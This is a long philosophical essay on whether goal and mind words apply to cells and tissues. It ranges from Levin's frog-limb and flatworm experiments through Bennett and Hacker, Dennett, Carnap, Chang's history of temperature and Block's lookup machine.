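An adult African clawed frog that loses a hind leg usually grows only a spike of cartilage in its place. In 2022, researchers at Tufts and Harvard reported better regrowth after they amputated a leg and covered the stump for 24 hours with a wearable device containing five drugs. According to the abstract in Fight Aging!'s *Imperfectly Regrowing a Frog Limb Using Growth Factors to Change Cell Behavior* (2022), the limb regrew over 18 months, its tissue changed markedly, and it recovered function.

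Descriptions of the new leg vary. Silver calls it "functional, nearly complete" in *Achieving a milestone, scientists regrow frog's lost leg*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Frogs Regrow Lost Legs in Breakthrough Experiment* describes a leglike structure with nerves, muscles, bones and "toelike projections". The second description is less exciting but shows more clearly what was still missing.

An engineering outlook did come before this result. A year earlier, in a summary of the work titled *Brief multi‐drug treatment via a wearable silk‐hydrogel bioreactor*, Murugan, Vigran and Miller (2021) said they wanted to control conditions at the wound "without having to micromanage every molecular cascade". This fits Levin's advice to leave the construction to the cells, but doctors have long treated broken bones the same way. They set the bone, put it in a cast and let the cells mend it, and few would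 say that this commits them to a theory of cellular intelligence.

Someone who thought of the leg purely as a collection of tissues with different chemical needs could also have decided to use a mixture of drugs. Russell, Miller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states* that an earlier version of the device used only progesterone. The legs improved, but their structure was limited and the frogs hardly used them. The researchers then developed a mixture to stimulate the many kinds of tissue in a leg.

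Leg regrowth is one of Levin and Resnik's examples of a small intervention with a large result. Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes an earlier experiment in which changing the voltage led tadpoles to regrow lost legs. The voltage change contained no information about toes, muscles or nerves, so the cells must have supplied that information.

That is good evidence that the cells can build a leg once something triggers them, but weaker evidence that they pursue the leg as a goal. One push can topple a long row of dominoes without the dominoes having a goal, and if someone removes a domino from the middle, the row stops falling there. The comparable test for the frog would be to damage the new leg halfway through its growth and see whether the cells compensate.

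Russell and colleagues' study compares gene activity in treated and untreated frogs over the first week, long before anyone could assess leg regrowth. It also shares several authors with the 2022 work, so it doesn't establish whether the treatment works when other researchers use it.

### Barium and simulated conditioning

Levin's group also ran the barium experiment for which Chis Ciure and Levin calculated a search efficiency of about 21. In *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019) kept flatworms in a solution of barium, which blocks the channels that let potassium through cell membranes, until the worms replaced their heads with ones that tolerated barium.

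The researchers compared gene activity in normal and adapted heads and concluded that barium probably kills cells by overexciting them. When they tested this with drugs, blocking chloride and calcium channels helped normal heads survive their first exposure, and blocking another family of channels, TRPM, removed the tolerance from adapted heads.

Levin often presents this as cells solving a problem that is new to them. But a toxicologist who had never heard of TAME might well have run the same experiment, since toxicologists routinely ask whether organisms become tolerant of a poison. Describing the cells as having a goal helps more in choosing the next question, which is how they find a useful response among thousands of genes without trying every combination.

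Mental language had a clearer role in the work on gene networks, which consists entirely of computer simulations. In *Gene Regulatory Networks Exhibit Several Kinds of Memory*, Biswas and colleagues (2021) tested published models of gene networks in which each gene is either on or off. They tested for several kinds of memory, including the kind that Pavlov found in dogs, and some models passed. In 2022, Biswas and colleagues extended the work to models in which gene activity can take any value. Earlier stimulation changed how the simulated networks responded, without changing the connections between genes.

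An invented network shows how this is possible. At first, drug A turns on a response gene and drug B does not. A memory gene turns on when both drugs are present, and then keeps itself on. Once the memory gene is on, drug B can also turn on the response gene.

| Stage | Drug given | Memory gene | Response gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | B | Off | Off |
| Control | A, and later B | Off | On with A, off with B |
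| Training | A and B together | On | On |
| Test | B | On | On |

The network passes the test for association, since drug B works only after being paired with drug A. The control rules out the possibility that any earlier dose of drug A would have had the same effect.

A circuit designer would recognise the memory gene as a latch, a component that stays on once turned on, but would have had no particular reason to give the two drugs together and then test one alone. Biswas and colleagues borrowed that procedure from psychology. This is the best example of mental vocabulary leading researchers to an experiment that people with a different vocabulary might not have tried. It also shows that a system as simple as a latch can pass the test, so anyone who concludes that a gene network can learn should mean "learn" in a sense that covers a latch. A simulation can't show that the networks in living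 cells behave like the models, since real cells contain many other processes that could disrupt or erase the memory.

### Who deserves the credit?

DiFrisco and Gawne argue in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* that there is no empirical evidence that an "agency perspective" could advance experimental research. They think that feedback mechanisms, working at several scales and shaped by natural selection, better explain everything that agency is supposed to explain.

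DiFrisco and Gawne argue in part that explaining development by goals can be circular. If a biologist infers that a tissue has the goal of making a leg from the fact that it makes one, the goal can't then explain the leg. They therefore want goals to correspond to something researchers can detect independently of the outcome. The voltage pattern in Durant and colleagues' flatworms is a promising candidate, because the researchers could measure it before they cut the worms. But they focused on the cryptic worms that later grew two heads. To show that the pattern stores a target, someone would have to measure it in many cryptic worms, predict which will grow two heads, and then cut them all.

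In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a theory that competes with mechanisms and natural selection. He considers it a phenomenon that mechanisms produce and evolution favours. Photosynthesis is also made up of molecular processes, but biologists don't conclude that the word refers to nothing.

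Ball adds that natural selection alone explains less than DiFrisco and Gawne suppose. Foxes chase hares because doing so helped their ancestors survive, but that doesn't explain when a particular fox will give up or which way the hare will turn. To explain those things, biologists need to know how an animal weighs its hunger, its tiredness and the terrain. He compares explaining goals by natural selection alone to explaining vision without mentioning optics or the brain.

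This is a convincing defence of agency as a subject for research, and Ball accepts that some of its supporters have claimed too much. But it only partly answers the criticism about experiments. Biologists have kept the concept of photosynthesis because they can measure photosynthesis and have learned much from measuring it. Ball describes what a theory of agency might set out to explain, such as how an organism resolves conflicts between its goals. DiFrisco and Gawne could agree that this would be worth knowing and still ask what biologists have learned from the concept so far.

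Levin and Resnik point out that the new abilities of frogs and flatworms are all consistent with what biologists knew about genes and proteins, but that this knowledge "was not sufficient to discover them". They credit the discoveries to a research programme that deliberately applied the tools of behavioural science to unusual systems.

They are right that explaining a result is different from finding it. But their own account has to meet the same standard, because people can also reinterpret a discovery afterwards as the product of a goal-based approach. The published record gives them mixed support. Durant and colleagues started from the idea of memory and Biswas and colleagues from conditioning, but Pai and colleagues started from a pattern they saw using a dye. Published papers are imperfect evidence, since researchers often leave out the hunches that led them to an experiment. Levin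 may well have been thinking about goals in 2012 without mentioning them in a paper about eyes.

Levin and Resnik also argue that explaining a bioelectric network only by its electrical connections would be like explaining a computer program only by the equations for electricity and magnetism. Nobody could write software that way. But computer engineers have many levels of description between electrons and minds. They talk about latches, memory and feedback without supposing that the computer wants anything. So the comparison is a good argument against describing everything at the lowest level, but it gives little reason to prefer a mental description to a description of the circuit.

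A false idea can also lead to a true discovery, so a discovery doesn't prove the idea that inspired it. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. But a programme that keeps producing results is different from one lucky dream. If goal-based thinking repeatedly led researchers to discoveries that equally well-funded rivals missed, it would be reasonable for them to keep using it, whether or not they believed it.

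### When goal language misled biologists

Goal language has also sometimes misled researchers. Bourrat and Barron give two examples, one of which is the old view of worker bees as the queen's servants. Workers decide which larvae to raise as new queens, and they can replace a failing queen. The servant description seemed natural because workers also feed the queen and look after her young.

The other example is the belief that animals have traits "for the good of the species". In the 1960s, the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not run out of food. His critics objected that he had overlooked competition between individuals.

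Suppose that birds inherit their breeding habits, and that restrained pairs raise two surviving young while unrestrained pairs raise three. If 10 per cent of the birds are unrestrained at first, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds grows by half in each generation. After ten generations, about 86 per cent of the birds are unrestrained, even if this is bad for the group. Restraint can still evolve, for example if birds that lay fewer eggs raise more of their chicks. But a biologist has to show how it benefits the birds that practise it, or how competition between groups outweighs competition within them.

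In both examples, biologists assigned a goal without testing it. They could have followed Levin and Resnik's rule and disturbed the system, for instance by removing a queen to see what the workers did. The corrected accounts often use goal language too. Biologists now describe workers as controlling the queen, and many of Wynne-Edwards's critics came to describe genes as if they were trying to spread copies of themselves. So these cases are evidence against assigning goals without testing them, but they don't show that biologists should avoid goal language.

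Past mistakes about insect colonies are still a warning for research on tissues. Bourrat and Barron think it is a common mistake to credit a part with a goal that belongs to the whole. A researcher who is sure that a tissue "wants" to make a leg might never look for signals from the rest of the frog, just as researchers who saw worker insects as servants missed the workers' power over the queen.

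### The interventions and the vocabulary

There is good evidence that the interventions affect flatworms and frog embryos. The researchers compared treated animals with controls, changed the voltage by different methods, and reversed many of the effects. The interventions still fall well short of reliable control, since complete extra eyes appeared in 7.5 per cent of embryos and the hyperpolarising drug reset about a third of the two-headed worms. The animal experiments also come from one group and its collaborators, so a successful replication by a laboratory with no stake in TAME would strengthen the evidence more than another positive result from Tufts.

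The evidence for the mental vocabulary is weaker and varies by word. "Memory" and "setpoint" helped suggest some of these experiments, and engineers already use both words for machines. None of the experiments required anyone to believe that a tissue has a mind. Levin acknowledges in his 2022 paper that researchers can explore his hypotheses about bioelectric networks without accepting the framework's "minds everywhere" commitments. Durant and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether ideas about memory from neuroscience, or some other approach, will explain how cells cooperate to build a body.

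## Why let philosophy set limits before the experiments?

Durant and colleagues tested flatworms for a "pattern memory" without first settling what a memory is. Some philosophers think the conceptual work should come first, because no experiment can support a claim that makes no sense, and because scientists who don't know what their subject is may end up studying something else. Engineering-first researchers can reply that scientists have always changed the meanings of words as they learned more.

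### Parts and wholes

Bennett and Hacker, in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, argue that neuroscientists talk nonsense when they say that the brain thinks, decides or remembers. Maxwell Bennett is a neuroscientist and Peter Hacker is a philosopher, and by "nonsense" they mean a sentence that is neither true nor false. Their argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of a psychological word depends partly on the behaviour that gives people grounds for applying it. People learn the word "pain", for example, by learning which cries and movements justify saying that someone is in pain.
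2. Only whole living creatures can behave in these ways.
3. So "the brain believes" has no meaning if "believes" has its ordinary sense.
4. A statement has to make sense before it can be true, so no experiment can confirm a meaningless one, and it can't explain anything.

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) give the example of a small girl who sees a cat run under a sofa and goes over to look for it. We can say that she thinks the cat is there because of how she behaves, whereas her prefrontal cortex can't walk to the sofa, look under it or seem puzzled when the cat has gone.

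Bennett and Hacker accept that someone can be in pain without showing it, so they aren't behaviourists. They also have no objection to mechanisms. Flying, for example, is a wholly mechanical process, but it is the aeroplane that flies, not its engines. They call the mistake of crediting a part with what belongs to the whole the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Searle objected that a brain is part of a person's body and not of the person, and *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) raises a similar doubt. Their argument depends little on this point, because the brain is clearly part of a living animal.

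By this argument, it makes no sense to say that the salamander's limb tissue wants to build a foot. Bourrat and Barron also doubt that the tissue has a goal, but they rely on a biological test that some tissue might pass. A bacterium is a whole creature, so calling it thoughtful would not commit the mereological fallacy. But it would make sense only if something a bacterium does could count as behaving thoughtfully. Bennett and Hacker say that nothing an oyster does could, so they would presumably say the same of a bacterium.

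The third step is the weakest because it covers only the ordinary sense of a word. Bennett and Hacker accept that scientists may introduce new concepts. Balderas Rosas (2014) explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* that researchers can escape the charge by using a psychological word in a derived sense, by analogy, as a metaphor, or as a separate word with the same spelling. The charge then applies only to people who rely on the ordinary meaning when they draw conclusions.

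The word "information" shows why the choice of sense matters. Bennett and Hacker point out that a researcher can get information from a tree's rings without the tree containing a message, as a book does. The voltage pattern in a flatworm fits neither comparison well. Nobody wrote it as a message, but the worm's own cells respond to it when they rebuild the body, whereas only the researcher uses the tree's rings to learn about past droughts.

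### Sort of believing

Dennett replied that the discoveries of neuroscience justify extending the words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes him as saying that parts of our brains do something so much like guessing and deciding that it warrants "stretching ordinary usage to cover it". He thought that part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she knows much about doctors.

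Dennett also questioned whether philosophers can find out what makes sense just by consulting their own use of language. According to Sage's review of the exchange, *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, he held that how people use words is an empirical matter, and that no fixed set of rules settles it. He added that this way of speaking had helped scientists produce new explanations, so it would be absurd to ask them to give it up.

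Bennett and Hacker answered that nobody knows what follows from a "sort of" belief. A belief can give a person a reason to act, but it is unclear whether a "sort of" belief gives part of the brain a "sort of" reason for a "sort of" action. The child meets some of the usual criteria for belief, since she can say "Daddy is a doctor" and point to him, but a piece of cortex meets none. If resemblance were enough, they joked, a brain would also be "sort of" an ocean, because both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. This is a fair warning about loose analogies, but a process that weighs evidence and settles on one answer resembles guessing more than a brain resembles an ocean.

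They also disagreed about patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. In a test by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, the left half of one patient's brain received a picture of a chicken's claw and the right half received a snowy scene. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Roger Sperry explained such behaviour by saying that one half of the brain doesn't know what the other has seen, so the half that controls speech makes up a reason.

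Bennett and Hacker think that "know" adds nothing here. They accept that the cut nerves and the different functions of the two halves explain part of the behaviour, but think that talk of knowledge hides the lack of any further explanation. Someone who says that the right half "knows about the snow" can predict that the left hand will choose the shovel and that the patient won't mention snow, but so can someone who says only that the signals reached the areas controlling the left hand and not those controlling speech. So Bennett and Hacker are right that the word isn't needed. The claim that the sentence is meaningless is harder to accept, because the people who use it know what would show them to be wrong.

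In his foreword to Bennett and Hacker's book, the physiologist Denis Noble suggests testing any new use of a word by stating the opposite and asking whether any conceivable experiment could decide between the two. The claim that a one-headed flatworm has kept a hidden trace of the drug passes, because an experimenter can cut the worm and compare its regrowth with that of untreated worms. The claim that a bowling ball has a tiny goal fails, because a ball without one would roll in exactly the same way.

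Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, objects to letting armchair claims about people constrain models of the mind. He says he has found no case of cognitive scientists choosing a worse model of their data because it fitted such claims. Hunches can help scientists decide what to study, but they don't set the standard of success. This is a good argument against using ordinary language to choose between models, but it doesn't settle Bennett and Hacker's worry, which is about what people may conclude from the chosen model when they describe it in words such as "knows".

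### The search for a mark of the cognitive

Another argument for setting limits early is that cognitive scientists have to know which processes they are supposed to explain. If "cognition" includes a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a plant turning towards the light and a chess player planning a sacrifice, calling a process cognitive conveys very little. On this argument, the field needs a mark of the cognitive, a criterion for what counts as cognition, before anyone extends the word to bacteria.

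The philosopher Fred Adams proposed a strict limit on what counts as cognition in 2018, and Sims sets out Adams's case and replies to it in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Adams thinks that cognition requires internal states that are about something and have conceptual content, so sensing something isn't enough. A bacterium's receptors carry information about sugar, but someone with the concept of sugar can also think about it when none is around, or wrongly judge that a white powder is sugar. Adams concludes that bacteria and plants have only hardwired responses to information, and that calling these responses cognition harms cognitive science.

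Sims accepts that cognitive states must be about something, but denies that they must all involve concepts. He describes a continuum: at the weak end, an organism's internal processes direct it towards the conditions it needs to stay alive, so what a chemical means depends on the kind of organism. The strong end consists of concepts that a person can use when the object is absent. Sims argues that cognitive scientists study processes all along this range, so Adams's requirement would exclude much of the work in the field Adams wants to protect.

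This is a strong reply to Adams, who based his case on what cognitive scientists do. But scientists often study something because it contributes to something else. Vision researchers study how the lens of the eye focuses light without thinking that the lens sees. To show that bacteria belong in the same category as chess players, Sims needs principles that explain both. The approach that the philosopher Pamela Lyon calls biogenic aims to find such principles, starting from what cognition does for living things. She contrasts it with an anthropogenic approach, which starts from human abilities.

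Figdor also rejects the human standard in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, arguing that although people may learn about minds from the human case, it doesn't follow that humans set the standard for everything else. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pieces of Mind*, she considers whether a scientist's claim that neurons believe things is nonsense, a metaphor, a technical usage or literally true, and rejects all but the last. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) replies that most such claims extend older senses of the words, which may be behaviourist. A biologist who says that a plant "prefers" one soil might mean only that its roots grow there. That could be literally true without implying that plants and people have similar states inside them.

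A broad term can still be useful. Every object in a room has mass, and physicists explain a great deal with it because masses differ and the differences affect what happens. "Cognition" could be just as broad and useful if researchers could say how much of it, or which kind, each system has, and what difference that makes.

Facchin (2023) argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently supply a mark of the cognitive. A mark could be meant to capture the everyday notion of cognition, but it isn't clear that there is one, and an everyday notion wouldn't provide necessary and sufficient conditions anyway. It could instead be meant to capture a real scientific category, but cognitive science consists of many research traditions, and Facchin sees no reason to expect them to converge on a single category.

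If he is right, Adams can't use a mark to exclude bacteria, and the same objection applies to Chis Ciure and Levin's use of search efficiency as a mark to include them. The research can continue without a mark. Geneticists studied genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and biologists still disagree about how to define life.

### Changing the meaning openly

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that scientists could improve a vague word without first discovering its true meaning. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he described explication, the replacement of a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, as simple as possible, and fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws. His example was "fish", which once covered whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists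 adopted a narrower concept because they could make many more true general statements about the animals it covered.

An explication isn't true or false, but it can be better or worse. The table applies Carnap's requirements to two of the engineers' concepts.

| Requirement | "Goal" as a state that a system returns to by correcting its own errors | "Intelligence" as the capacity to reach the same goal by different means |
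|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Keeps persistence and the possibility of failure, but drops desires and reasons | Keeps problem-solving, but drops understanding and judgement about which goals are worth pursuing |
| Exactness | Good, once someone specifies the system and its setpoint | Poor, until someone says what counts as a different means |
| Fruitfulness | Good, since control theory covers thermostats, body temperature and autopilots | Unproven for cells and tissues |
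| Simplicity | A short definition | A short definition, although Levin and Resnik add a long list of characteristics |

"Goal" does well on Carnap's criteria except similarity, and he didn't require a close match. "Intelligence" is harder to judge, because someone has to decide which methods count as different before testing anything. A thermostat connected to both a gas boiler and an electric heater might have one or two methods of warming a room, depending on how finely we divide them.

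In a 1963 essay, the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject. People puzzled by an ordinary concept want to understand that concept, and a new one doesn't help them. He compared explication to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, handy for many jobs, but that some jobs need a more specialised tool.

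Both sides were right, but about different questions. A definition of "goal" in terms of error correction may be exactly what a surgeon needs to make a stump regrow a leg, but it doesn't settle whether the tissue wants a leg in the ordinary sense of wanting. The danger is that someone establishes a claim in the new sense and then draws a conclusion that follows only in the old one. This risk is greater with "intelligence" than with "goal", because people also use intelligence to decide whose opinions to respect. Levin's advice to drop the quotation marks around mental terms makes this mistake easier to make, since quotation marks can warn readers that a word has changed its meaning.

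### Chalmers's refined attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a middle course for describing AI systems, in which researchers work out which propositional attitudes a system has. These are attitudes, such as belief and desire, towards a claim about the world. Finding out which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active may be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system represents an earthquake as an event that has happened or as a goal.

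Chalmers expects that researchers will have to refine the crude everyday terms "belief" and "desire". He proposes a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which could include a mouse's map of its surroundings. He thinks a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. People don't usually think that having a model or a goal requires a mind, so researchers can discuss these states without first deciding whether AI systems have minds.

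This largely avoids Strawson's objection, because Chalmers doesn't claim to have shown that the thermostat believes anything in the old sense. His proposal also gives researchers a reason to refine the terms, since they need to distinguish a system's goals from its picture of the world. But the definitions still need work, as Chalmers acknowledges, and Taylor would have asked for a different word than "goal", because he thought a goal required desires and beliefs.

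### How thermometers corrected the idea of heat

The history of the thermometer is a good reason to doubt that a concept has to be clear before anyone can measure it. As the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), people began with sensations of hot and cold, and they trusted early instruments partly because the readings mostly agreed with these sensations. Later they used the instruments to correct the sensations. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has just been in cold water, but a thermometer gives one reading.

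A numbered scale needs fixed points, but the boiling point of water was less fixed than people had assumed. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc removed the air from some water and heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. Steam turned out to be a more reliable fixed point than the water itself. But thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points still disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read about 44 and one filled with water about 26. Nobody could check which liquid expanded evenly against the true temperature, because that required a thermometer already known to be correct.

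In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, even when made of different materials. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature, and physicists used his definition to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, scientists rely on an earlier, imperfect standard, and they can later use the results to correct it.

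Researchers on cognition might make progress in the same way, by starting with ordinary judgements about which animals are clever, building tests that mostly agree with them, and using the tests to correct the judgements. But the analogy may fail in several places. An early temperature scale had freezing and boiling water near its two ends, but researchers on minds disagree about the lower end of their scale, where they would have to place thermostats and bacteria. Existing measures of goal-directedness also disagree too much to meet a standard like Regnault's. For example, a ball rolling downhill can score almost as high as an amoeba on search efficiency, but Orseau and colleagues' method favours a mechanical account of falling objects.

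Cognition may also be more than one thing. Discovering this could be progress, as it was when physicists separated temperature from the amount of heat. But nobody yet has a theory that does for cognition what Thomson's did for temperature. Experience raises a further difficulty, because we can check a person's sensation of heat against a thermometer, but we have no instrument that measures the sensation itself.

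### Is gradualism a philosophical prior?

Critics can also accuse the engineering side of setting limits before the experiments. Levin starts from gradualism, with "no bright line" between cognition and physics, and uses experiments only to place each system on the continuum. Gradualism used this way is a philosophical prior, because experiments that only place systems on a continuum can't show that the continuum is wrong.

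Levin's main argument for gradualism was that parents without true cognition couldn't plausibly have had offspring with it. But a series of small steps can connect two things that differ in important ways. For example, no generation of Latin speakers raised children who spoke Italian, yet Latin and Italian are different languages.

A gradual change can also produce a fairly sharp threshold. Imagine a gene that helps to keep itself active, as in a simple biological memory. Let *x* be how far its activity is from a neutral level, and *a* the strength with which it reinforces itself. A simple model is

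d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + tanh(*ax*)

where tanh is a curve that rises steadily at first and then levels off. If something briefly pushes *x* above zero, what happens next depends on *a*.

| Strength of self-reinforcement (*a*) | After a small push |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | The effect falls to about a third in 10 hours and disappears |
| 0.99 | The effect falls to about a third in 100 hours and disappears |
| 1.01 | *x* settles at about 0.17 and stays there |
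| 1.10 | *x* settles at about 0.50 and stays there |

If *a* increases slightly from parent to offspring, a parent at 0.99 can have offspring at 1.01. Only the offspring can keep a trace of the push permanently so, at least for this ability, offspring can have what their parents lack. The difference would hardly matter to two animals that live only a day, but it could matter a lot to later generations with stronger self-reinforcement.

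Levin could reply that lasting memory is only one ingredient of cognition. If learning, planning and the others crossed their thresholds at different times, there might be no single line between cognitive and non-cognitive creatures. This is a better argument for gradualism than the one about parents and offspring, and researchers could test it by measuring many abilities across many species. A continuum would be supported if the abilities appeared one by one in different orders, but if a large group of them regularly appeared together, it would be reasonable to draw a line there.

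The disagreement is narrower than the slogan about bright lines suggests. Levin writes of "major transitions in cognitive capacity", so he doesn't deny that large changes happen. He and Resnik even draw a line themselves, saying that a thermostat meets the minimum for intelligence and granite doesn't. Evolutionary continuity is a good reason to look for simpler versions of human abilities in other creatures, but it doesn't show how simple a creature can be and still have them, or that every difference is only one of degree.

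### Which limits survive?

Philosophical limits are most useful when they expose an ambiguity. Sprevak gives the example of "consciousness", which can mean being awake or being aware of something in particular. Patients in a vegetative state have cycles of sleep and waking, but they aren't aware of particular stimuli. Waking and awareness seem to depend on different brain systems, so a researcher who used one word for both could look for the wrong mechanism. It also helps to clarify "memory" in gene networks, where the word may refer only to a latch that stays on.

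Other limits only reflect how people speak. The rule that people think and brains don't is useful to anyone who wants to use "think" in the ordinary way, but a neuroscientist can't learn from it what brains do. Rupert points out that if we reserve "perceive" for states of the whole person, we may find that people never perceive and instead do something very similar that needs another name. Adams's criterion has the same weakness if its only effect is that biologists need a new word for what bacteria do. Keestra and Cowley add that neuroscientists have found functions such as language and perception to be widely distributed and interconnected, which challenges traditional concepts of them.

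Some limits turned out to be factual assumptions that experiments could overturn. Levin describes experiments in which trained flatworms' heads were cut off, and the tail pieces regrew into whole worms that retained some of the training. This counts against the common belief that an animal can't remember what it learned with a brain it no longer has. Bennett and Hacker could accept the result without changing their argument about parts and wholes, since the whole worm shows by its behaviour that it remembers.

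Experiments have also overturned claims that attributed minds too widely. In the 1850s, the physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of headless frogs. A frog would wipe the acid off with the nearest foot and, if he had removed that foot, might use the other one. The frog seemed to reach the same goal by different means, and Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord was conscious. Bennett and Hacker credit the physiologist Charles Sherrington with ending the idea of a "spinal soul" by explaining how the cord coordinates its responses.

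Bennett and Hacker's limit on machines is now open to challenge. They wrote in 2006 that computers cannot literally calculate, because calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. By their own account, people judge whether someone has this grasp by what the person can do, such as explain a step or correct a pupil's mistake. Language models now do both. Bennett and Hacker could reply that these systems don't behave enough like living human beings, but they would then have to say which behaviour is missing, and engineers could try to build a machine that has it.

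## Does successful prediction and control show that a mind is really there?

Suppose that training turns out to be the best way to change what a living gene network does, and that rewriting a setpoint turns out to be the best way to regrow a limb. An engineer might conclude that the network and the limb have minds, if only simple ones. A critic could accept both results and still doubt the conclusion, because the argument has a gap:

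1. Treating the system as minded gives the best prediction and control of it.
2. Therefore, the system is minded.

"Minded" here means having goals, memories or beliefs. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question. The argument needs a premise that connects what works for the people dealing with the system (line 1) to what is true of the system itself (line 2).

### Three ways to fill the gap

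- Usefulness as definition: to be minded is simply to be a system that people predict and control best by treating it as minded. The conclusion then follows with certainty.
- Usefulness as evidence: mental descriptions work because the system really has goals, memories or beliefs, much as a street map works because the streets are where it shows them. The conclusion is then probable.
- Usefulness as permission: success entitles people to use mental words. The conclusion then shrinks to "we may call the system minded".

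Suppose a mechanic says that an old car hates cold mornings. This is useful because it predicts that the car won't start in January and suggests keeping it in a garage. If usefulness is the definition of having a mental state, the car really does hate the cold. If usefulness is only evidence, something about the car must explain the pattern, but it may just be a weak battery. If usefulness is only permission to talk this way, the mechanic can do so without implying anything about the car. Most people would choose permission, because they know that a battery can explain the pattern. Nobody yet has such a complete mechanical explanation for a flatworm's behavior.

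### A machine that looks up its replies

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that poses a problem for defining a mind by usefulness. Its programmers write out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When a questioner types a remark, the machine picks a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the second line. After the questioner replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with the three lines so far and prints the fourth.

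This machine only searches a list and copies out the next line, yet a questioner will do best to treat it as intelligent. If they mention that the last train isn't running, it may suggest a taxi, and if they point out a mistake, it may apologise. Block judged that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in the conversation came from the programmers. If he was right, treating a system as intelligent can be useful even when it has no mind.

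Behaviour can also mislead in ordinary life. Sheffield, in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, gives the example of people in a dictatorship who all praise the leader, whether or not they mean it. A secret ballot might show who is loyal and who is afraid, but no set of questions would expose Block's machine.

The obvious response is that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply to every possible sequence of remarks. Suppose the questioner has 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn and takes 30 turns. The machine would need replies for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that can hold such a conversation and fit in a room must therefore produce its replies without storing one for every sequence. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber has developed this point in defence of conversational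 tests.

This is a good reply if usefulness is treated as evidence, because evidence only has to be reliable in the world we live in. A fingerprint is good evidence that someone was in a room, even though two people could conceivably have the same prints. But the reply doesn't defend usefulness as a definition, because Block's objection only requires his machine to be logically possible, not practical. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, "has a heart" would not mean "has kidneys", and imagining one exception is enough to show this.

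An engineer's better reply is that conversation isn't the only way to intervene. Someone could open the machine and change "Paris" to "Lyon" in one stored conversation about the capital of France. The machine would still say "Paris" in all the others, whereas a person who came to believe that the capital was Lyon would change many answers at once. So for a technician with access to the stored conversations, treating the machine as a believer isn't the best way to predict and control it.

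This reply saves the definition only by making it relative to an observer's tools, so the machine has a mind relative to the questioner's tools but not the technician's. Levin accepts that kind of relativity. The position is coherent, but someone who holds it can't also say that the machine has, or lacks, a mind that observers have failed to notice.

### Real patterns

Dennett tried to say when a useful description also picks out something real. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he proposed that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a point-by-point list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

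He illustrated this with 900-dot pictures of black bars in which some of the dots were wrong. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A sender can instead say "five evenly spaced black bars" and then list the errors. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an ideal code needs only about 73 bits for the errors. If 25 per cent are wrong, it needs about 730, so the total is still under 900 even with the short message about the bars. If half are wrong, the errors alone take 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and the picture no longer contains the pattern.

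Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were patterns of this kind in people's behaviour. He compared them to centres of gravity. A hoop's centre of gravity is in the empty space in its middle, but a crane operator who ignores a load's centre of gravity may tip the crane over.

On this account, wanting to use a pattern doesn't make it real, because whether a shorter description exists is a fact about the data. But the pattern in a system's behaviour doesn't show what produces it. "It replies like a sensible person" describes conversations with Block's machine as compactly as conversations with a person. Dennett could have accepted this because he didn't think belief required a matching inner state for each belief. Anyone who thinks it does will want evidence about the system's internal workings.

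A successful theory can also be wrong about what is happening inside the system it describes. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the efficiency of an ideal heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. He thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, which doesn't exist. Later physics dropped caloric but kept the part of his picture that he needed for the result, that heat has to pass from something hot to something cold. Similarly, "the tissue wants a leg" might work well because the tissue does correct its errors, rather than because it wants anything.

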